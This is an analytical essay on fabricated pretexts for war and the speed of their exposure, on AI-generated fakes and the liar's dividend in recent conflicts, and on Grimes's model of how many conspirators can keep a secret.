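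The cases also differed in who could see the evidence. In 2022 the separatists themselves published the files that revealed the fabrication, so anyone could start checking within minutes. At Suez and Tonkin the decisive evidence sat in government archives, where even skilled outsiders couldn't examine it. The IAEA could expose the Niger papers quickly, but only after the United States had handed them over.

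Exposure also depended on who won the war, as the German and Soviet cases showed. American investigators likewise disproved Curveball's story fairly quickly because their army had occupied the place he described. Valdai is a useful test of whether the internet has sped up exposure, since it is the most recent case and came with almost no footage. Outsiders doubted the claim on the first day, but nobody has yet publicly settled whether it was true.

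The trend may also reflect which cases have had time to surface. A pretext from 2003 that took as long to expose as Tonkin would not come to light until 2044. Lists of recent fabrications can therefore include only those exposed quickly, while lists from the 1930s can also include those that took decades. Exposure would seem to be speeding up even if nothing had changed. The table supports the narrower conclusion that fabricators who publish video or hand documents to outsiders risk rapid exposure. It gives no good reason to think that governments' secret files now become public any sooner.

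### What the count leaves out

The table cannot show how often fabricators get caught, because nobody knows how many fabrications have never been exposed. Eleven of the pretexts above are exposed. If another eleven have escaped notice, the detection rate is 50 per cent, and if 99 have, it is 10 per cent. Historians cannot estimate the number of unexposed fabrications from the cases they have found. The eleven are not a random sample of exposed fabrications either, because famous wars attract more researchers. Three of them also come from a single week of one Russian campaign, so they are weak evidence of how other governments would fare.

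In 1962 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved Operation Northwoods, a set of plans for blaming Cuba for violence that Americans would stage or invent. The schemes included sinking a boat full of Cuban refugees, faking the hijacking of passenger planes, and destroying a drone with aircraft disguised as Cuban fighters. President John F. Kennedy rejected the operation, so nobody used it as a pretext and it has no exposure lag. The public learned of it more than 30 years later, and only because a review board was collecting records on Kennedy's assassination. Other records can no longer come out, because the CIA burned nearly all its files on the 1953 coup in Iran, in which its agents had posed as communists and bombed at least one prominent Muslim's house.

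Some suspected pretexts remain in dispute. In September 1999 bombs destroyed apartment buildings in Buynaksk, Moscow and Volgodonsk, killing about 300 people. The Russian government blamed militants based in Chechnya and sent ground troops there within weeks. Investigators attributed the bombings to Khattab, a Saudi-born commander in Chechnya, and in 2004 a Moscow court sentenced two men to life in prison for taking part. The militants had a plausible motive. Khattab and the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev had led an incursion into neighbouring Dagestan in August, and Russian forces had been fighting them there.

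Critics of this account, including former FSB officer Alexander Litvinenko, accused the FSB, Russia's security service, of planting the bombs to justify a war and bring Vladimir Putin to power. Their main evidence comes from Ryazan, where on 22 September residents saw strangers carrying sacks into the basement of an apartment block. Police found a detonator, and a first test indicated the explosive hexogen. Two days later the head of the FSB said his agency had put the sacks there as a training exercise and that they contained sugar. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, rejected calls for an inquiry, and an unofficial commission got few answers from the authorities.

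The Ryazan episode is a strong reason for an independent investigation, but it does not establish who bombed the other buildings. A historian who lists the bombings as a fabricated pretext is therefore assuming that the critics are right, though if they are right, a list without the bombings omits the deadliest false flag in modern Russian history.

The USS Maine shows that such a list can also include too much. A 1976 study by US Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, most likely from a coal fire next to the ammunition. A 1998 study for National Geographic gave more support to the mine explanation than his did. If Rickover was right, the correction took 78 years, longer than any lag in the table. But he was probably correcting an honest mistake, and there is no good evidence that anyone staged the explosion.

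### Why early doubt did not stop the wars

The simplest reason exposure came late is that there was very little time. Japanese troops attacked on the night of the Mukden explosion, Germany invaded Poland the morning after Gleiwitz, and American aircraft bombed North Vietnam within a day of the supposed second attack. People with access to the evidence sometimes had doubts early enough, but expressed them in private. Herrick sent his warning before the bombing, and the State Department analyst suspected the Niger papers in October 2002, nearly five months before the IAEA's public statement.

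In the American cases the deadline came even earlier, because Congress voted before the doubts became public. Congress passed the Tonkin resolution 17 days before Stone's article. The Senate voted for war with Iraq in January 1991, five days before the Los Angeles Times cast doubt on the incubator story. In October 2002, 77 senators and 296 representatives authorised the next war with Iraq, five months before ElBaradei announced that the Niger papers were forgeries. Members who had voted in favour could not easily attack the evidence afterwards without admitting they had been careless.

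The Niger papers were exposed as forgeries 13 days before the invasion, long enough for politicians and newspapers to react. Support for invading Iraq had risen from about 50 per cent in August 2002 to 66 per cent in March 2003. Kaufmann argues that the "marketplace of ideas" had failed. In theory, open debate in a democracy weeds out bad arguments for war because their supporters have to defend them in public. He argues that the information needed to refute nearly all the administration's claims was available before the war, inside and outside the government.

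Kaufmann gives five reasons why it made so little difference. The White House controlled what intelligence the public saw. The president's authority on national security gave his claims more weight than those of his critics. The press, independent experts and opposition parties did not push back hard enough. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made people more willing to believe in threats. The fifth reason, which comes from the theory of voting, is that the administration changed the question. Suppose most people oppose a war because they think the enemy can be contained. A government that cannot win that argument can raise a second question on which its opponents disagree. If enough of them decide that the second question matters more, they will support the war without changing their minds about the first.

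Before 2002 the main question about Iraq was whether the United States could stop it from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. The administration then began asking whether Saddam Hussein would attack Americans directly. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that he was unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack with weapons of mass destruction, but in polls late that year 70 to 90 per cent of Americans expected him to use such weapons against their country eventually. Few politicians wanted to argue in public that a foreign enemy might be less hostile than he seemed. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq from July to October 2002, and Kaufmann found that none of them challenged the claims about Saddam's intentions or the supposed nuclear threat.

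This helps explain why disproving one piece of evidence had so little effect. The IAEA could show that a letter from Niger was forged, but no inspector could disprove a prediction about what Saddam might do. The administration could also fall back on separate claims about chemical weapons, germ weapons and al-Qaeda. Even the failure to find any weapons changed few minds. David Kay, who had led the American search, said in January 2004 that he did not think they had existed. In polls that February and March, 57 per cent of Americans still believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the war, and 52 per cent believed that it still had them.

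In *Roundtable 9-21* (McAllister, Caverley and colleagues, 2017), a set of reviews of Schuessler's later book, the historian David Greenberg thinks the debate over Iraq was livelier than this account suggests. Commentators opposed the war in every medium, reporters quoted sceptical weapons experts, and senators such as Ted Kennedy and Robert Byrd spoke against it. In his view, the marketplace worked but "the wrong ideas won". Kaufmann also says that many experts voiced their doubts in public, so he and Greenberg mainly disagree about whether a debate has failed when the truth is available but loses. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist reviewing the same book, puts more weight on timing. A leader who exaggerates a threat speaks first and sets the terms of the debate, then has a "grace period" before critics find an effective reply. A president needs only a few weeks to get a vote through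 Congress.

### How often do leaders lie, and does open debate catch them?

In *Why Leaders Lie*, the political scientist Mearsheimer argues that leaders lie more to their own citizens than to other governments. He thinks this is especially true in democracies that start wars of choice, meaning wars not forced on them by imminent danger. A dictator can go to war without much public support, but an elected leader needs that support and may exaggerate a threat if the real evidence is weak. Mearsheimer also argues that voters rarely punish a lie about foreign policy unless the policy fails.

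Mearsheimer's evidence for the first claim is open to the same objection as a count of exposed pretexts. He says he had to work hard to find cases of governments lying to each other, and concludes that they seldom do. But lies between governments may stay hidden longer, because fewer people hear them and the records are secret. He offers his arguments as a theory for others to test and does not claim to have tested them systematically.

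Schuessler agrees that presidents often deceive the public before a war but finds "little outright lying". He and Mearsheimer differ partly over definitions. Mearsheimer defines a lie as a statement the speaker knows or suspects to be false, or an arrangement of true facts meant to imply something false. He distinguishes lying from concealment and from spinning, which stresses the convenient facts. By that standard he counts four major lies in the case for invading Iraq, including the claim to know for certain that Saddam had banned weapons. Schuessler groups lying, spinning and concealment as deception. He accepts that Bush and his aides may have believed the intelligence, and says they oversold the threat.

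He contrasts this with blame-shifting, in which a leader hides a decision to fight and waits for an incident that seems to force him into war. He expects leaders to prefer blame-shifting when a war is likely to bring heavy losses and be unpopular, as Roosevelt's was in 1941, and overselling when they expect an easy victory. Jonathan Caverley, another reviewer in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, doubts that the amount of deception varies much. He asks why presidents wouldn't lie before every war if lying does them almost no harm and brings them support.

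Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, argues that in a democracy, a free press, professional soldiers and officials, and rival parties make a deception likely to come out, so leaders who fear the consequences avoid deceiving. He made this argument in *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013), an exchange about Roosevelt's conduct in 1941. Roosevelt exaggerated the Greer incident, but he did not try to exploit five other incidents involving ships in the Atlantic that year. Newspapers were interviewing sailors back from the convoys, and Reiter thinks most Americans understood what the navy was doing. In polls that July and August, 50 to 55 per cent wanted the navy to protect convoys to Britain, which was more than Roosevelt had publicly agreed to do.

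The historian Marc Trachtenberg replies in the same exchange that leaders who fear exposure can instead tell fewer people. In early 1941 American and British officers met secretly in Washington to plan a joint war, while the administration was telling Congress that aid to Britain would keep the United States out of the fighting. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, later told a congressional committee that he had called the talks on his own initiative. Historians did not learn that Roosevelt had authorised them until Britain opened its records in 1972. Reiter answers that a contingency plan is not a decision to go to war, noting that the United States was still updating its plans for a war with Canada in the 1930s. That is a fair point about Roosevelt's intentions, but the press and the opposition did not find out about the talks at the time, and by Reiter's theory they should have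 had a good chance of doing so.

Schuessler also sees the need for public consent as both a deterrent to deception and a motive for it, since a leader who could ignore the voters would have no reason to deceive them. Fear of exposure should deter a leader when *p* × *c* > *b*, where *p* is the chance of exposure while the leader can still suffer for it, *c* is the political damage it would do, and *b* is the benefit of the deception. Long delays make *p* small. Eden had been out of office for ten years when Nutting published his book, and Johnson had been dead for more than thirty when the NSA released Hanyok's study.

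The Iraq War is a better test of *c*, because much of the exposure came during Bush's first term. Approval of his handling of the war fell from 71 per cent in March 2003 to between 41 and 46 per cent in April 2004. Kaufmann attributes the fall to continued fighting and American casualties, because belief in the original claims had hardly changed. Bush won re-election that November. This fits Mearsheimer's view that voters punish failure more than lying, although half of Americans in one 2003 poll said they would be less likely to accept such claims from Bush in future. Iraq also harmed a later administration by making people sceptical of its accurate warnings about Russia in 2022.

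None of this refutes Reiter, because his theory is about deceptions that leaders decided not to attempt, which leave little trace. Greenberg makes a similar criticism of Schuessler, who studied three wars that one democracy fought and none that it avoided. Greenberg suggests looking at cases such as September 2013, when President Barack Obama backed away from bombing Syria amid strong opposition. Northwoods would be a more direct test, since President Kennedy was given a detailed plan for deception and rejected it. But he may have done so because he did not want to invade Cuba rather than because he feared getting caught.

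## What has AI-generated evidence done in wars so far?

All the AI fakes described below circulated in wars that had already begun, and no government cited any of them as its reason for starting one. The separatist films of February 2022 did support a case for invasion, but the tricks investigators found in them did not rely on AI. What AI could do for a pretext therefore has to be inferred from fakes made for other purposes, such as claiming a victory, and from real evidence that people dismissed as AI-made. The most useful cases are those where officials or state media spread the fake, because a government has to vouch for a pretext.

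### Fakes in the two Iran wars

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, some of the most visible fakes came from accounts with official-sounding names. Tuquero, a reporter at the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that accounts on X with names such as "Iran's Reply" had no connection to the Iranian government. Their posts, which included AI-generated images, drew hundreds of thousands of views and sometimes millions. A view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so these figures don't measure how many people believed the images.

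Inside Iran, by contrast, many people did not believe in real danger. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026), written with Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS, describes Iranians who assumed their government was inventing or inflating the death toll until they saw the damage themselves. Israel sent evacuation warnings to Tehran that described areas vaguely or wrongly, or that arrived at night during an internet blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and forged official messages circulated at the same time, so residents had to guess which warnings were real. This distrust predated the technology by decades, and a population that trusted its government would probably have coped better with the same fakes.

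The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Soon afterwards, fake videos showed the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire, and one X user claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk it. US Central Command replied that "the Lincoln was not hit" and that Iran's missiles had not come close, according to GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026). The navy could easily refute the fake because it knew the condition of its own ship, but the public had to trust Central Command, at least until someone outside the military saw the carrier.

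Some fakes came from organisations that readers had more reason to trust. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted a satellite image of an American radar in Qatar, supposedly destroyed by an Iranian drone. Manisha Ganguly of The Guardian says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that the image was AI-generated and the post had almost a million views.

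Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, describe how other AI-generated pictures, from Iran, misled editors at international news organisations, including their employer, the German broadcaster DW. Journalists began to suspect several pictures from a news agency called SalamPix, and when newsrooms searched their collections they found many more. Editors normally treat an agency credit as part of a picture's provenance, so the SalamPix credit helped the fakes get past them.

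There is no reliable count of the AI fakes in either war. GovCon Wire reports that Clemson University researchers identified at least 62 social media accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that those on X alone had published 59,403 original posts. That figure includes posts of every kind, not just AI fakes, and covers only one side. Older methods also remained in use. A TikTok video that appeared to show an Israeli F-35 being shot down had millions of views, but it came from a video game.

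AI-generated fakes have mainly slowed the work of people who investigate possible war crimes. Sam Dubberley, who leads digital investigations at Human Rights Watch, told the Reuters Institute that fakes had not fundamentally changed his team's methods. His investigators can spot obvious fakes quickly, but they have more material to sort through and face more public doubt about what they confirm. They must also show that a picture is not synthetic, as well as where and when it was taken. When a crisis moves from accusation to attack overnight, even a modest delay could mean that a fabricated pretext is exposed only after the first strike.

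### Trump's video of Kharg Island

On 30 August 2026, President Donald Trump posted two videos on Truth Social, his social media platform, showing explosions engulfing the oil terminal on Kharg Island in the Gulf. He wrote, "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!!" The island handled 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports before the war. Both videos were made with AI, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and no such attack took place.

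The post was hard to dismiss because the United States and Iran had exchanged fire hours earlier, for the first time since July. In *Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'*, Stewart and Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters that it was unclear whether Trump was making a threat or an attack was in progress. The White House and the Pentagon did not immediately answer questions. Within hours, Reuters had used detection software to establish that the footage was most likely synthetic, and had found no evidence of an attack.

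The software could supply only the first of those findings. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) likewise combined several kinds of evidence. Three detectors rated the video as likely to be AI-generated, the explosions looked odd, and a person in the video stayed strangely calm. The fact-checkers also searched the news for reports of an attack and found none.

Vice President JD Vance said the next day that Trump does not announce military action on social media but was "sending a message to the Iranians". He added that Trump "likes to switch it up on social media a little bit" (Associated Press, *Vance says Trump likes to 'switch it up'*, 2026). Iran called the post "laughable".

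The video appeared six months into the war and showed an American attack on Iran rather than an Iranian attack on Americans, so it was not a fabricated pretext. But it does show how much a fake's effect depends on who posts it. The same footage from an unknown account would have been one more implausible clip. Reporters had to take it seriously because the man who posted it could order such an attack and had just ordered a smaller one. Foreign readers, unlike Iran's government, could not find out what was happening on Kharg by asking people there.

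### Captured towns in Ukraine and cloned voices in Sudan

*Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026), a study for ISW published in September, finds that Russian sources increasingly use AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim control of areas in Ukraine that their army has not seized. The videos exploit open-source investigators' habit of treating footage of soldiers in an identifiable place as evidence of where the front line runs. Ukrainian troops who still hold a town can challenge such a claim by filming themselves there. An invented border raid is harder to disprove because it was supposedly over before anyone arrived.

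War broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, found that most of the disinformation was false text or real footage with a false description. The AI fakes were often voice recordings. In October 2023 a TikTok account posted recordings in which the deposed president, Omar al-Bashir, seemed to criticise the country's military leaders. TikTok removed the account after the BBC investigated it. In March 2024 there was another recording, in which Burhan seemed to discuss an attack on civilians with a senior officer. The Sudanese fact-checkers at Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated.

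A third recording is the closest to a pretext because it concerned responsibility for the war itself. In it, Hemedti seemed to conspire with leaders of a civilian political alliance before the fighting began. Members of the public had made it with AI, and it circulated on X in March 2024 with its origin disclosed. Other people later shared it as genuine, and Sudan's national television broadcast it. The war was almost a year old by then, so the recording could not have helped to start it, but it gave viewers false evidence about who had planned the war. The case also shows that a government or broadcaster can use a fake it did not commission, even one made as satire or a warning, once it circulates without its label.

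### The photograph of the graves at Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media first reported at least 168 dead, most of them children. On 2 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. He wrote that they were for "more than 160 innocent young girls" killed in the bombing.

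People who doubted the photograph gave two incompatible explanations. Rigot recounts that some accounts run by Iranians abroad who oppose the government called it AI-generated. In India, the lawyer Shashank Shekhar Jha told a politician who had shared the photograph that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His reply gained more than 600,000 views, and the next day he repeated the claim under another picture of the same burial site.

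Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, began with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, and found Araghchi's post. It also found the photograph on Reuters' website, dated 2 March and credited to an Iranian government media office and a news agency. This established when the picture had appeared, but the source was still the Iranian government, which had an obvious interest in the story. Alt News therefore checked the location by comparing one of four further photographs, posted by Iran's embassy in India, with a Google Maps image, and identified the site as the cemetery in Minab.

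The match disproved the Indonesian story. It was also strong evidence against AI generation, because a generator asked for a field of graves would be unlikely to reproduce the layout of one particular cemetery in several pictures. Geolocation alone could not rule out that someone had altered a real photograph of the cemetery. But within days other checkers reached the same conclusion about the picture, and Eikdar (2026), in *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?*, published on 5 March by the news site IranWire, judged that pictures of the graves did not appear to be AI-generated.

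Eikdar also cautioned that the pictures showed far fewer than a hundred graves, although the official death toll was much higher. There could be innocent reasons, since digging was still going on and some families may have buried their children elsewhere. The photograph was authentic and the school had been bombed, but Araghchi's caption misdescribed the victims. Iranian state media later put the number of dead at 155, including 73 boys and 47 girls, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump sår tvivl om USA's ansvar i missilangreb på iransk skole* (2026).

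### A fake funeral and a blanket

A different picture made the real one harder to defend. On 3 March an X account posted a picture of what looked like a funeral for the schoolchildren, with bodies wrapped in white cloth and framed portraits beside them. Zarah Sultana, a British MP, was among those who shared it. Dawn's *Fact check* (2026), published in Pakistan that evening, pointed out that the frames beside two of the bodies were identical and that no credible news organisation had carried the picture. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, consulted Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, who also concluded that it was AI-generated.

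The account that had apparently posted it first then admitted as much. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) of the funeral picture, the user wrote that they had shared it "symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy". The user may well have meant no harm, and the deaths were real. But anyone who wanted to deny the deaths could now point to a proven fake from the same town and week.

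Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that opposition media and Iranians abroad had rejected verified images from Minab as fake because "the lighting is too good" or because a scene looked like a performance. They had done no forensic tests. Meanwhile, her team at WITNESS was receiving more requests than ever to examine suspected AI material.

The checkers who exposed the funeral picture also looked for visual oddities, but what they found was stronger evidence than good lighting, which is common in genuine photographs. Two different families are unlikely to own identical frames with identical contents, and some of the portraits had no faces at all. Oddities can still mislead. When Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced within Gaza, went online to raise money for food, Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation because the lettering on his blanket was garbled. He spent hours trying to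 convince strangers that he existed. Rigot explains that misspelled English is common on mass-produced cloth in places where people treat the words as decoration.

### Trump on the evidence from Minab

The graves could show that many people had died, but investigators needed other evidence to determine whose missile had killed them. Four photographs showed missile fragments at the school. Snopes' *Saturday Edition* reports that Taija PerryCook of the fact-checking site concluded that the photographs were authentic and the fragments came from an American Tomahawk. Analysts who spoke to PolitiFact checked that a video of a missile landing next to the school did not come from another time or place, then looked for signs of AI or other alteration and found none. The video did not show the strike on the school itself, though smoke was already rising from that direction.

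The research group Forensic Architecture and Sky News found that a second wave of strikes hit the neighbourhood while families and rescuers were there. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture told Democracy Now! that footage of the second wave showed the outline of a Tomahawk, a missile that, among the countries fighting, only the United States had. Internal US military inquiries also pointed to US responsibility, according to *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026), an article for the left-wing site Truthout.

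Trump's answers changed over the summer. On 24 June he told reporters that missiles had been flying everywhere and that he had seen nothing to suggest the one at Minab was American. On 14 July Fox News asked him about a letter from Democrats calling for the release of the military's investigation. He said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened, and suggested that the photographs of American munitions "are AI", Zhang reports. He refused to say whether the public would ever see the investigation.

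This is close to what worries people about pretexts. A head of government dismissed evidence against his forces as synthetic more than four months after the event, when independent checkers had already examined it. He did not need to show that any particular photograph was fake. His own military had investigated the strike, so he was in a much better position than the checkers to settle the matter. It is unknown how many people he persuaded, or whether he believed what he said.

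The Minab case contains two kinds of false dismissal. In the first, members of the public reject real material as fake because it conflicts with what they already think. Mohamed calls this a "perceived AI deepfake". In the second, someone embarrassed by real evidence tries to benefit by claiming it is fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

### Does dismissing real evidence work?

The best-known experiments on the liar's dividend concern scandals, not wars. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno describe five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real misconduct by a politician from a written report or a video. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, while others read an apology or were shown no response. The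 researchers then compared the groups' support for the politician.

The researchers tested two versions of the false denial. One stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other tried to rally supporters by blaming political opponents for the story. Both raised support and worked better than apologising or staying silent. But they helped mainly when the evidence was a written report, and had little or no effect when it was video.

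If that pattern carried over to war, a leader could more easily dismiss a leaked memorandum than a recording of staged violence. It may not carry over, because the participants were citizens judging a politician's character, not officials deciding whether to fight, and an accusation against a foreign enemy might produce stronger loyalties. They also took part before generators could produce realistic video with matching speech. They may have been less willing to believe denials about video because they thought video was hard to fake, and fewer people have reason to think so now.

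Mohamed's study of Sudan offers evidence from an actual war, although it is not an experiment. She collected the most-liked comments under two posts on X and sorted them by whether the commenter trusted the post. One was the post in which Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, shared the fake recording of Burhan. The other was a statement by a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, about a leaked recording of himself and two other men disparaging the 2018 revolution. The recording was genuine, but Ardol said that it was AI-generated, that samples of his voice were publicly available, and that his opponents had made it, so he used both of the arguments that Schiff and her colleagues tested.

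| Post on X | What it carried | Comments | Distrusted the post | Trusted the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gould, March 2024 | A fake recording, presented as real | 106 | 82.1% | 9.4% |
| Ardol, July 2023 | A claim that a real recording was fake | 105 | 91.4% | 1.9% |

Only two of these 105 commenters accepted Ardol's denial. Many argued that the recording was too complicated for AI to have made. It contained local slang, private jokes and voices talking over each other, and one listener had noticed a navigation device in the background. That argument was reasonable given the limits of the software in 2023, but it grows weaker as voice cloning improves.

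Most of Gould's commenters also reached the right verdict, but often for reasons unrelated to the recording. Distrust of Gould or his motives made up 37 per cent of the reasons Mohamed identified, and the possible use of AI only 10.3 per cent. Some of the people she counted as distrustful believed Burhan had spoken the words and defended him, in one case by arguing that the buildings he wanted to occupy would be bombed anyway. The 9.4 per cent she counted as trusting the post therefore underestimates how many people the recording deceived.

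Mohamed concludes that people judged the recordings mainly by their own political loyalties. Her evidence fits that view, but it comes from the most-liked comments on two posts about different men, and such comments are not a fair sample of Sudanese opinion. She herself warns against inferring beliefs from social media comments. If she is right, the public's response to an AI-made pretext would depend heavily on whom it accused. People who already hated the accused would need little convincing, and a detector's result might not change their minds.

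### Deepfakes in front of military planners

A government deciding whether to retaliate has sources that commenters on X lack, including its own troops, satellites and intercepts. Evidence about the public is therefore a poor guide to whether a fake could mislead the people who advise on the use of force. In late 2025, two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the NATO Communications and Information Agency, hosted a more direct test of how AI-driven deception affects military decisions. The company Reality Defender inserted deepfakes into realistic scenarios for experienced planners. GovCon Wire reports that the fakes distorted even these planners' perceptions and influenced their actions.

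This is the most relevant of the tests because of who took part, but the published result is weak evidence. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it benefits if armed forces believe that their staff cannot spot fakes. GovCon Wire's account does not give the number of planners, the share who were deceived or a comparison with planners who saw no fakes. If participants could not telephone a unit or request a surveillance flight before acting, as a real headquarters could, the trial measured how well they judged pictures, which is only part of how a command decides what has happened.

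Even a convincing result would apply only to operational planners, who work out how to carry out a campaign. Political leaders decide whether to start a war. They may see less of the underlying evidence than their staff, as Johnson did in 1964, and they may welcome a reason to act. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, fears instead that AI deception could make military and civilian leaders trust digital information so little that they fail to unite against a real attack.

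## Does AI leave fewer insiders who could talk?

A government that based a pretext for war on AI-generated footage could involve fewer people than older fabrications required, so there would be fewer who might later confess. It would still need some insiders, and it might leave records with an AI company. In 2026, such records exposed covert operations run from Russia, China and Iran.

### Five roles in a fabrication

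Somebody has to order a fabrication, stage the event, produce the evidence, vouch for it and present it to the public.

| Role | Who has filled it | What AI can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Leaders, generals, heads of secret services | Drafting and planning, but not the decision |
| Staging | Soldiers in disguise, people who supply uniforms, explosives or bodies | Everything if the event exists only on film, little if there has to be a real explosion |
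| Producing evidence | Forgers, camera crews, coached witnesses | Most of it, though someone has to operate the software |
| Vouching | Intelligence analysts, army spokesmen, doctors | Very little, because audiences trust a particular person or office |
| Presenting | Ministers, diplomats, broadcasters | Very little, for the same reason |

AI removes the most insiders from fabrications that rely on film. Whoever made the chlorine-plant video of February 2022 needed men to act out a firefight in the dark and someone to film them. The burnt-car scene used three bodies from a mortuary, so somebody had to hand them over. One or two people at a computer could now generate footage of either scene, which gives video some of the secrecy that forged letters already had. Forging letters never took many people, and after more than twenty years nobody has proved who made the Niger papers.

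People still have to vouch for the evidence and present it, but, as with Curveball's story, they don't have to know that it is false. A fake that convinces a government's own officials also reduces the number of insiders who could talk, because those officials repeat it sincerely and have nothing to confess. But deceiving officials is riskier than recruiting them in one way, because they may notice something wrong, as the State Department analyst did with the Niger papers.

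An invented attack also contradicts what people in the area remember. Border guards, air-defence crews and hospital staff know that nobody was shot at or brought in wounded, and they never agreed to keep a secret. The residents of Valdai were witnesses of this kind. AI cannot reduce the number of such witnesses, but a government can choose a place with few of them, or one where all of them are soldiers under orders.

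### How many people can keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how long a secret lasts. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, would involve too many people to stay hidden. The model gives each of *N* people the same chance *p* of leaking in any year, deliberately or by accident, and assumes that a single leak exposes everything. The chance that nobody leaks in a given year is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes uses this as a constant yearly rate. The probability *L* of exposure by year *t* is then:

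*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

Suppose, for illustration, that *p*, each person's chance of leaking in a year, is 1 per cent. With 50 people, the chance that nobody leaks in a year is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the yearly rate is 0.395. The chance of exposure over five years is then 1 − e^(−0.395 × 5), or 86 per cent. With five people the yearly rate is 0.049, so if AI let a government manage with a tenth of the people, the chance of exposure over five years would fall to 22 per cent.

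The result depends heavily on *p*, which Grimes estimated from three real secrets that insiders exposed. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the equation for *p*:

- **PRISM.** Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed this internet surveillance programme of the NSA in 2013, after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about it.
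- **Tuskegee.** The US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin had become a known cure. Peter Buxtun exposed the study in 1972. Grimes counted 6,700 people.
- **FBI forensics.** Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the bureau's laboratory, exposed unsound forensic methods in 1998, six years after the bureau knew of the problem. Grimes counted 500 people.

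PRISM gave the lowest estimate, about four leaks a year for every million people who know the secret. The FBI case gave an estimate about 60 times higher. The table applies both rates to the same two groups over five years.

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | Exposure with 50 people | Exposure with 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustration) | 86% | 22% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest estimate) | 5.9% | 0.6% |
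| 0.000409% (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.1% | 0.01% |

With Grimes's figures, both groups would almost certainly keep the secret for five years, and replacing 45 people with software would make hardly any practical difference. But he chose numbers that favoured the conspirators, to make his case against huge conspiracies stronger. He assumed that 30,000 people knew about PRISM, when probably far fewer did. If 300 did, the estimate of *p* would be a hundred times higher. His lowest figure is reasonable for arguing that a secret shared by 411,000 NASA employees would come out, but because it is a lower bound, it can't be used to show that a secret shared by 50 people is safe.

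The original paper also covered secrets whose keepers die off, which suits a staged attack better than a programme that needs constant upkeep. It multiplied the current year's rate by all the time elapsed, with the odd result that the probability of past exposure fell as people died. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the rates over time instead:

*L* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*(*s*)] d*s*)

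Here *N*(*s*) is the number of people still alive at time *s*. Deaths now slow the growth of the risk but never reverse it. When *N* is constant, the equation reduces to the earlier one, so the worked example still holds.

### What the model gets wrong

Even after the correction, Grimes wrongly uses the chance of at least one leak in a year instead of the expected number of leaks, so the rate can never exceed one a year. Under this formula, even a secret shared by a billion people would take three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied the same leak rate week by week and found that a plot involving about 887,000 drug-company employees would reach 95 per cent in 45 weeks. The yearly formula gives about three years for the same group. The flaw matters much less for small groups.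 Correcting it raises the 86 per cent in the example to 92 and leaves the 22 per cent unchanged.

The choice of cases biases *p* upwards. All three secrets came out, and the estimate cannot include secrets that never did, whose keepers were presumably better at staying quiet. Grimes acknowledges the problem but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. That may be true for surveillance and medical scandals, but it is less certain for a small military operation whose members expect prison or worse if they talk.

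The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, so it misses the effect of which people AI replaces. Suppose five senior planners each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year and 45 junior staff each have a 1.1 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent, and the chance of exposure over five years is still 86 per cent. Without the junior staff, it falls to 2.5 per cent, rather than the 22 per cent the model gives for five people with the average chance of leaking. Replacing junior staff could also reduce exposure by less than the model predicts, because senior people write memoirs, as several of the Suez participants did.

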